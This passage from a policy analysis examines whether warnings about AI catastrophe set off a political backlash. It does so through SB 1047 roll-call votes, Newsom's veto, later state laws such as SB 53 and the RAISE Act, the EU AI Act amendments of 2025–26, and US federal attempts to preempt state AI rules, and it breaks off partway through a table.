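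The last column matters more than it would in most legislatures because a California bill needs the votes of more than half of all members (21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members). Not voting therefore hurts a bill as much as voting no, but it leaves no opposition on a legislator's record. The official tallies don't separate members who chose not to vote from members who were absent.

### Why some reports give other totals

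Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the Assembly vote that SB 1047 had passed 41–9. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the result as 49–15 in its press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The official record and FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, both list the vote as 48–16.

Assembly rules probably explain why the three counts differ. According to the news site California Globe, members who miss a vote may add theirs until the chamber adjourns that day, and members who have voted may switch sides, as long as nobody objects and the outcome stays the same. Fortune's 41 is the number of votes a bill needs to pass, so it looks like a count taken when the bill passed. Wiener's figures and the official ones both total 64 votes, so one member switching from aye to no after the press release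 would account for the difference.

### The Senate between May and August

Support for the bill fell from 80% of all 40 Senate seats in May to 75% in August. The drop looks sharper among senators who voted, from 97% to 77%. The bill lost two ayes and gained eight noes, while the number of senators not voting dropped from seven to one.

At least one senator who voted for the bill in May must have voted against it in August. Nine senators voted no in August, but only eight had not voted for the bill in May: Shannon Grove, who voted no, and seven who didn't vote.

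Party numbers suggest that two senators switched from aye to no. Five of the seven senators who didn't vote in May were Republicans. A sixth, Marie Alvarado-Gil, left the Democrats for the Republicans that August, and Open States lists her under her new party in a later vote on another bill. Her move gave the Republicans nine seats, which matches the nine noes in August. If that vote followed party lines, these six non-voters voted no, Grove voted no again, and the only two Republicans who had voted aye in May, Scott Wilk and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, switched to no. This is an inference, because the totals would also fit a vote in which one Republican still supported the bill and one Democrat opposed it. But it is hard to construct a plausible breakdown in which many of the bill's supporters turned against it.

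The bill's contents do not easily explain the timing, because the August version was milder. According to the Senate's analysis, the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". A supporter of the bill had told CalMatters (2024) that removing the planned Frontier Model Division weakened it.

Organised opposition to SB 1047 grew over the summer. A Senate committee analysis from the spring listed nine opposing organisations, all business or technology associations. By 28 August the list had more than 150 names, most of them start-ups, along with San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. More than 130 founders had signed Y Combinator's letter, so many of these names may have come from one organised effort rather than from separate decisions. The list of supporters barely changed, from 41 to 43. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears on both August lists.

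The arguments that senators read also changed. In the spring analysis, the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would protect the largest developers from new competitors. In the August analysis, it complained of "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". This direct attack on the catastrophic scenarios behind the bill is among the better evidence that the sponsors' warnings gave opponents material to use against it. But legislative staff choose which passages to quote, and the group already opposed the bill in April, so nothing that happened between then and August provoked its opposition.

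### Who withheld support in the Assembly

The Assembly had 79 members on 28 August, because one seat was vacant. Members holding 60% of all seats voted for the bill, and they made up 75% of those who voted.

Twenty-three Assembly members, all Democrats, had voted for the bill in at least one committee, and 19 of them voted for it again on the floor. Jacqui Irwin, who had supported it in the Privacy Committee in June, voted no. Liz Ortega, Wendy Carrillo and Carlos Villapudua didn't vote.

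Republicans moved from not voting to opposing the bill, as they seem to have done in the Senate. Six Republicans sat on the three committees, and five of them didn't vote the first time the bill came before them. All six voted no on the floor. By then they could respond to a well-publicised fight over the bill, which a San Francisco Democrat had introduced and several prominent Democrats had rejected.

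The 15 non-voters make the Assembly result harder to interpret. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records all of them except Ortega and Sabrina Cervantes voting on other bills that day. Some of these 13 may have stepped out when SB 1047 came up, but the Assembly's rules allowed them to add their votes later that day, and none did. Members also abstain deliberately. The journal records several who changed an aye on another bill to "Not Voting" after the count.

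So Ortega's missing vote probably means nothing, while Carrillo's and Villapudua's look like withdrawn support, since both had voted for the bill only 13 days earlier. Even with all 13 counted as opponents, the bill would still have passed the Assembly, but by 48–29, a much narrower margin than 48–16.

### The other votes of the same day

SB 1047 was contested, but its 16 noes in the Assembly were ordinary for a contested bill, based on a rough comparison with 21 other votes in the journal for the same day. Fifteen of those bills met no opposition. Among the most opposed were a tenancy bill, which passed 52–16, and a water bill, which passed 53–17.

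The number of Democrats who opposed SB 1047 was less ordinary. Seven voted against it, and nine more didn't vote. Only one Democrat, Jasmeet Bains, voted against the tenancy bill, and she was also the only one to vote against the water bill.

AB 2655 is the closest comparison because it also put duties on large technology companies, requiring big online platforms to take down election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. The Assembly gave it final approval that day by 59–8, with only Democrats in favor and only Republicans against. All seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047 voted for AB 2655, as did six of the nine who hadn't voted on SB 1047.

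These votes give some support to claim 2, that opposition to safety proposals exceeded the usual level, because the seven Democrats were willing to regulate Meta and Google that afternoon but not to pass SB 1047. They provide little evidence either way on claim 3, which blames alarming language. The two bills differed in cost, in legal risk and in how hard companies fought them, and Democrats had their own reasons to worry about election deepfakes two months before a presidential election. Individual circumstances matter too. Evan Low, one of the seven, was running for Anna Eshoo's Silicon Valley seat in Congress, and Eshoo had just asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

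However, SB 1047 got further through the legislature than AB 331, a 2023 bill against discrimination by automated decision systems. An appropriations committee held AB 331 back, so it never reached a floor vote. SB 1047 got further even though its sponsors had an apocalyptic reputation and nobody had presented AB 331 as a defence against extinction.

AB 331 also shows that roll calls can miss opposition to a bill. Legislators can kill a bill without a floor vote by leaving it on the suspense file or never giving it a hearing. Most bills that reach the floor already have a majority, often because their authors gave up the provisions that threatened it. Wiener's amendments in June and August may have won votes that the original bill would have lost. The Assembly's 48 ayes therefore show support for the final text, but they don't show how the version with a Frontier Model Division and a perjury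 penalty would have fared.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, which CalMatters reproduces, Newsom objected to the bill's design, above all its focus on the largest models. He wrote that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

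Newsom also rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in national security risks. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted". OpenAI and Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo had all argued that the subject belonged to the federal government, so his disagreement suggests that he was not simply repeating what lobbyists had told him.

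The veto has other possible explanations. In his message, Newsom pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor has obvious reasons to keep them there. Investors with ties to Newsom had lobbied against the bill. He was also widely expected to run for president, and may not have wanted to alienate technology donors or voters who worried about AI. His message endorsed the bill's goal but rejected its method, which suits someone in that position. These explanations are compatible, but Newsom himself gave only the first.

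His later conduct casts doubt on that first explanation. A year after objecting that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, he signed SB 53, which uses the same size threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the threshold had been the obstacle, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The two bills differed more in what developers had to do and what they might have to pay.

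Whichever explanation is right, the veto is weak evidence of a backlash among legislators, because majorities in both chambers had approved the bill. Newsom vetoed well over a hundred bills in 2024, on all kinds of subjects. In the month before this veto, he signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, so he evidently did not oppose regulating AI in general.

Legislators could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had received 30 ayes in the Senate, but its Assembly vote was six short of that threshold. Legislators never held an override vote. That isn't a sign that they regretted the bill, because the California legislature hadn't overridden any governor for more than forty years.

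### The laws of 2025

The table below compares SB 1047 with SB 53 and two versions of the RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed the first version in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million per model | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue |
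| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

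The original RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model it covered (10% of $100 million). Hochul's changes cut them to $1 million. That is negligible for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so the RAISE Act and SB 53 both depend heavily on publicity and on companies wanting to be seen keeping their promises. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The state can fine a large developer for failing to publish or follow its safety plan even if nobody has been harmed, whereas the final SB 1047 allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat.

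News reports often give SB 53's final vote as 29–8, sometimes without naming the chamber. It must have been the Senate, because 29 ayes can't pass a bill in the 80-seat Assembly. The Senate vote on SB 1047 was 30–9. SB 53 left out the audits, release ban and heavy fines that companies had hated most in SB 1047, yet it won almost the same share of the vote, 78% compared with 77%. The most likely reason is that both votes mostly followed party lines, so neither the strictness of the bill nor the tone of its supporters made much difference in the Senate.

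New York's votes are even harder to reconcile with a legislative backlash. Nine months after Newsom's veto, the RAISE Act passed the state Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22, with a release ban much like the one in SB 1047. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly, and the industry later spent heavily to stop his run for Congress. New York has fewer AI developers than California, so its legislators had less to lose. But if SB 1047 had shown that such bills were politically dangerous, they had time to learn that before voting, and nearly all the senators still voted for the RAISE Act.

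In both states, the effective resistance came from the governor. A company that wants to stop a bill in the legislature must persuade dozens of members, while a governor can stop or rewrite it alone. Governors also answer for the whole state's economy, and both Newsom and Hochul had national reputations to consider. One would expect this pattern if concentrated lobbying was the main cause of the resistance, although a governor might also have better advice on whether a bill is workable.

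In 2025, legislators in Illinois and Michigan also introduced bills requiring safety plans for frontier models. The Michigan sponsor, Sarah Lightner, was a Republican.

Two other California bills, both still pending in 2026, dealt with the outside checks that SB 53 had left out. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire auditors, whereas these two bills sought to create a regulated profession and give developers a reason to use it.

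### Weaker laws, or the first laws?

People who regret the veto can cite the table. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and required yearly audits from 2026. Instead, it got a transparency law a year later. New York then weakened its own act to resemble California's law, so the veto may have led to weaker regulation there too.

People who think the campaign succeeded can point to a traceable path from the defeated SB 1047 to SB 53, the law that followed. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, perhaps the bill's best-known critic, to advise the state on rules for frontier AI. Their report in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. Newsom would have found a second veto much harder to explain,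 because he had promised that California would "not abandon its responsibility" and the new bill followed his own experts' advice.

These two accounts are compatible because they use different baselines. The first compares what happened with what would have happened if Newsom had signed SB 1047, and the second with what would have happened if nobody had proposed it. Only the second comes close to claim 4, that safety policy ended up weaker than it would have if advocates had said less. On that comparison, the claim looks wrong for California, because without SB 1047 there would have been no veto message, no promise to act and perhaps no expert group.

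In a more demanding version of claim 4, advocates would have proposed something like SB 53 at the start of 2024, in calmer language. Such a bill might have become law a year earlier. But it might also have faced the same associations and the same governor, with no stricter bill to make it look moderate. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 after declining to endorse SB 1047, and it is unclear whether it would have been as welcoming without the earlier fight. The roll calls can't settle that, but they show that legislators were ready to pass much more than either governor was willing to sign.

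## Whether the EU AI Act supports the claim

Weiss-Blatt's argument about Europe needs a different test from the one about California, because the AI Act became law in 2024 and the EU only began to retreat from it later. If alarm about extinction caused that retreat, we would expect the EU to have cut back the rules that the alarm helped to produce.

### The Act's two parts

The older part of the Act regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including hiring, credit checks, education and medical devices. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, check its training data, document how it works and allow for human oversight. These duties apply whether the software uses a large language model or a small model trained on old CVs.

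The newer part regulates general-purpose models whatever people use them for. According to Mazzini's *EU AI Act* (2025), slides from a talk by the Act's lead author, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also document their models and inform the companies that build on them, although open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless they fall into a higher tier for "systemic risk". This tier can include models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Their providers must also assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. This tier is the part of the Act that most resembles SB 1047.

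### When general-purpose models entered the text

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft focused on specific uses of AI, so it didn't suit ChatGPT, which has no single use, as TVBS explained in a profile of Gabriele Mazzini. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, twelve weeks after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. It wanted rules for foundation models (also called general-purpose models). Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

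The order of events fits Weiss-Blatt's claim in Techdirt that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had successfully pushed the EU to include general-purpose systems. But the article doesn't document this, and the idea was in the draft before the letter. About two months after ChatGPT's release, the research programme AlgoSoc noted that the text already defined general-purpose AI and left the Commission to work out how the high-risk rules would apply to it.

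The letter may still have helped to make the rules stricter. According to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*, leading members of the European Parliament who worked on the Act responded to the letter with a public statement calling for a global AI summit. Later that year Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, warned that AI might cause human extinction. The clearest record of influence by people worried about very powerful AI dates from after the Act passed. LawAI, an institute that studies how governments should prepare for transformative AI, reports that its director advised the EU's AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose models.

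Other people wanted the same rules for different reasons. AlgorithmWatch, a group concerned with the harms of automated systems, called talk of doom a red herring and demanded regulation of general-purpose AI in the same statement. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the Act, said in July 2023 that reality was about "what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios", as Vanham and Gordon (2023) reported in *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’*. Existential-risk advocates probably influenced the second part of the Act, especially its higher tier, but it is unclear how much of it would have existed without them. They can't have inspired the basic scheme for high-risk uses, which was already in the 2021 proposal.

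### What the critics objected to

One of the Europeans Weiss-Blatt cites is Mazzini, who said that the regulatory bar had perhaps been set too high. According to a parliamentary question by Androuët (2024), *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the remark appeared in a Bloomberg column on 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force. Mazzini feared that legal uncertainty would hold back European companies.

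In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Mazzini told Spence he worried that start-ups selling hiring software would struggle to comply without agreed technical standards. He also criticised the ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, which came from the Parliament. Both complaints concern the Act's rules on particular uses of AI. But he also said that some policymakers had focused too much on "extreme, hypothetical risks".

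A later interview supports Weiss-Blatt much better. In September 2025 Mazzini told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Swiss newspaper, that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he said ChatGPT had set off "apocalyptic scenarios" and a rush to legislate. Lawmakers then added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law, when they could have started a separate, more careful process. He wanted the EU to stop the Act and either undo it or change it substantially.

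Mazzini's account is an insider's testimony that alarm made the law worse, but he blamed haste as well as fear. Some of the haste arose simply because the terms of the Commission and the Parliament were about to end in 2024. He was also defending his own design against other people's additions. Two critics who share his low opinion of the Act don't think the rush explains most of its faults. Silicon Continent pointed out that the high-risk categories and the tangle of supervisory authorities had other origins. Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, saw big problems in the Act's basic legal concepts. Mazzini's own slides criticise both the growth in bans and high-risk uses and the vague rules for general-purpose models.

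The complaint that Weiss-Blatt quotes from Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness was about technology regulation in general. That month Draghi also criticised excessive caution about AI, telling the European Parliament that Europe should move from trying to restrain it to learning how to benefit from it. A year later he proposed suspending the next phase of the Act, on high-risk systems in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, until the EU understood its drawbacks better. He also criticised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for raising European companies' data costs by 20% relative to American ones. His proposed suspension didn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which had taken effect six weeks earlier.

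The evidence from companies that held back products is weaker still. Sam Altman didn't name a law in his December 2024 remark about Sora, and no part of the AI Act applied until 2 February 2025. OpenAI might have been preparing for it, but the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, already applied. Erixon wrote that companies had also cited the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act, which governs access to data, as reasons to keep new AI services out of the EU. The clearest complaint about the AI Act came from an unnamed American entrepreneur, who told Silicon Continent's author that he would not sell his AI tutor in Europe. The Act treats AI tutors as high-risk, so this objection too concerns the older part of the Act.

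### The omnibus of 2025 and 2026

By the autumn of 2025, Denmark and several other governments had joined Draghi in calling for a pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 (Borg Bugeja, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*). Lawmakers later dropped the link to standards and made those deadlines the fixed starting dates.

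They also separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package to finish them before the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. They took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation then.

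The table follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the amendments.

| Rule | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, but 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
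| Training staff to understand AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including the higher tier | From 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | No change |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

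Some companies gain more than sixteen months from the delay. The high-risk rules don't cover a system that was on the market before they began to apply, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A private company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without following them. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products fall under the high-risk rules, and moved machinery to a separate regime. Even so, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only gained time.

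Lawmakers amended only one paragraph of the chapter on general-purpose models, which covers the codes of practice that providers can follow to show compliance. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act, but it still has to assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. Lawmakers considered formal approval unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect.

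Meanwhile, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained power. If the same company makes both a model and a chatbot built on it, the office now generally supervises the chatbot too. It can inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties for obstruction. On 2 August, less than a week after the omnibus took effect, the Commission also gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

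The EU mostly delayed and softened the part of the Act that existential-risk advocates had the least to do with and kept the part they cared about, so the retreat is poor evidence that their warnings backfired.

Timing may also explain the difference. The duties for general-purpose models had already applied for three months when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and it is easier to postpone a rule before companies have started to follow it. But the power to fine providers of those models had not yet taken effect, and lawmakers could have delayed it along with the high-risk rules. They were also under pressure to cut more. Four of the Parliament's political groups, from the liberals to the far right, said the simplification didn't go far enough, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

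Alarm could also have contributed to the delay indirectly. According to Mazzini's slides, the Commission had more than 70 follow-up tasks, including a code of practice and guidelines for general-purpose models. Work on these may have taken staff and attention away from the high-risk rules. This is speculative, though, and the EU would have had to write technical standards anyway, because the high-risk rules already relied on them in the 2021 proposal.

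### Other reasons for the retreat

In the preamble to the omnibus, lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in writing the technical standards for high-risk systems and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. These delays made compliance more expensive than expected. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes the same delays. The explanation fits what lawmakers postponed, though governments often prefer a technical explanation to a political one.

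Economic worry was another cause. The AI amendments belong to one of ten simplification packages that the Commission has put forward since February 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The others cover subjects such as farming, chemicals and defence. Since the EU was also loosening rules in many fields without warnings of extinction, it might well have loosened the AI Act without any panic. The think tank Bruegel considers the links between regulation and innovation relatively weak, so the economic argument may be mistaken, but it could still have influenced politicians.

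American pressure is harder to assess. Vice President JD Vance called the Act "excessive" in 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. Large technology companies also pushed for a delay. In the Parliament's debate, the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* concludes that public sources can't show how much outside pressure mattered compared with the practical problems.

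The contents of the omnibus suggest that the United States didn't dictate them. The EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall largely on American companies. By Silicon Continent's count, American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024 and European companies produced three. The US government may have cared more about the Digital Markets Act, which a senior State Department official blamed for "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI.

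The EU AI Act also provides little support for claim 4, that raising the alarm left safety policy weaker than it would otherwise have been. Mazzini may be right that a separate, slower process would have produced clearer rules for general-purpose models. But that process would probably have continued into 2025, when the EU was simplifying its laws and the United States was threatening tariffs. Lawmakers might then have passed clearer rules, much weaker ones, or none.

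## Federal efforts to block state AI laws and the reaction to them

The United States had no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so federal politicians fought mainly over whether to stop states from making their own AI rules. Some observers of that fight think the larger backlash has been against AI itself and against attempts to block its regulation.

Semafor's David Weigel wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that the AI industry was discovering a populist anger that had grown faster than many in both parties expected. Some of Trump's supporters shared it, worrying about jobs, lonely young men and the decline of reading. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser, David Sacks, represented Big Tech, whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned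 with the base". Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety groups instead.

A writer in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, saw the same anger and regretted it. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, which the writer blamed on "popular backlash" driven by fear of rapid change. The writer also traced the ban itself to SB 1047, saying that federal legislators "took note of this near-miss" and started working to restrain the states. If so, a safety bill provoked Congress into seeking the ban, and the public's dislike of AI then defeated it. The first part of this account applies Weiss-Blatt's argument to Congress.

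### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. New presidents often undo their predecessors' orders, so the repeal is weak evidence of a reaction to safety advocates.

In May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. The committee approved the bill 30–24 along party lines, and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the moratorium would resolve a patchwork of state rules, The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, later called the moratorium "a messaging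 amendment" that its supporters had never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). The full House passed the budget bill with the moratorium included. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

The Senate was using a budget procedure that allows a bill to pass by a simple majority but restricts it to budgetary matters. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to pause their AI laws to qualify for additional federal broadband funds, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

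Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a leading opponent of the moratorium, agreed on a compromise that cut it to five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or image. But the exemption applied only to "generally applicable" laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, argued that no law aimed specifically at AI would qualify, such as a requirement to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. In a statement on the committee's website, she also listed decades-old robocall laws among those that would be blocked.

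Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Steve Bannon and other populists contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and that she abandoned the deal on Monday night. She then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium entirely. After 4 a.m., the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

Cruz was among the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium, although he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, opposed the whole budget bill. Days earlier, Republican Senator Steve Daines had thought both sides had a good argument, and fellow Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis had leaned towards the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium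 Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025).

A close contest could end 99–1 because, once the moratorium was certain to lose, its remaining supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, but the Texas Tribune (2025) named four of them, Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, as among the most ardent opponents. Those four and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus made a majority of 51. A vote on the compromise would have shown much better how many senators wanted preemption, but Cruz withdrew it.

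Some of the opposition was also conditional. Blackburn said Congress couldn't block state laws "until" it passed federal rules on children's online safety and privacy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. She objected to leaving people unprotected in the meantime, and those federal rules would have overridden state law.

### What conservatives were defending

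Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked congressional leaders in a letter on 27 June to drop the moratorium. They praised the rest of the budget bill and shared Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. As examples of good state law, they cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, its rules on copyright and likeness, and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. They also objected that Congress was removing the states' powers without a proper public debate. They didn't mention extinction or frontier models.

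Other opponents had similar concerns. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI-related harm, and her legislature wouldn't meet in regular session again for two years. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would license companies to sell dangerous products "with impunity". Some religious conservatives objected to AI itself. Joe Allen, who appears on Bannon's *War Room*, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among the most blasphemous things a person could do.

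Safety advocates, who had a lot at stake, also lobbied against the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2025) warned that it would stop laws like SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. But the governors and parents had sufficient reasons of their own to oppose it. In the compromise, Cruz offered exemptions for laws protecting children and country singers but none for frontier safety laws, which suggests he thought he had to win over the defenders of those two groups, but not the safety advocates.

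### Preemption without a statute

Trump had not commented publicly on the moratorium before the July vote, though Cruz said Trump supported the compromise. On 18 November 2025, Trump complained on social media about "overregulation by the States". House Republicans were already considering another attempt, this time through the annual defence bill, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, Sanders and many Democrats opposed the new attempt, and it also failed in Congress.

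Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. Finally, he asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

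An executive order can't repeal a state law, and federal agencies were slow to carry this one out. The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026, but by late May the Commerce Department's list had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time, and What Comes Next*. The most visible change came in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act tried to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. No court had ruled by then, so it isn't clear how much the lawsuits influenced the change.

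On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the federal AI law it wanted. The White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to punish developers for other people's unlawful use of their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). Those two limits would have ruled out much of SB 1047. In their third attempt at preemption, Republican leaders hoped to attach it to a package of children's online safety bills, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* reported.

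In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, it would require independent audits of the largest developers every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A federal law like this could have been stricter than California's SB 53, which requires no audits.

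Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state duties for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan began rewriting it to override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules.

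Opinion on who should regulate what had also shifted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel on 1 December that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He had proposed a state bill on safety protocols, so he wasn't trying to avoid regulation of frontier models.

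### Was preemption a response to safety advocacy?

Nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Cruz said the bill would have had a "crippling effect on American AI", in an interview republished as The Daily BS's *Ted Cruz fears GOP senators' attempt to scrap provision in Trump's megabill* (2025). He also criticized Biden's order, Democratic attorneys general and Colorado's law, which he said turned AI into "the left's DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] police". But his main argument was that the United States might lose to China.

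The sponsors of preemption treated different kinds of state law very differently. The table compares Cruz's interview with the executive order and the framework.

| Kind of state law | Example | Cruz, June 2025 | Executive order, December 2025 | Framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Attacked SB 1047 | Named no such law | Block state rules on AI development |
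| Discrimination by AI systems | Colorado's AI Act | Attacked it | The only state law named | Block undue burdens on otherwise lawful uses |
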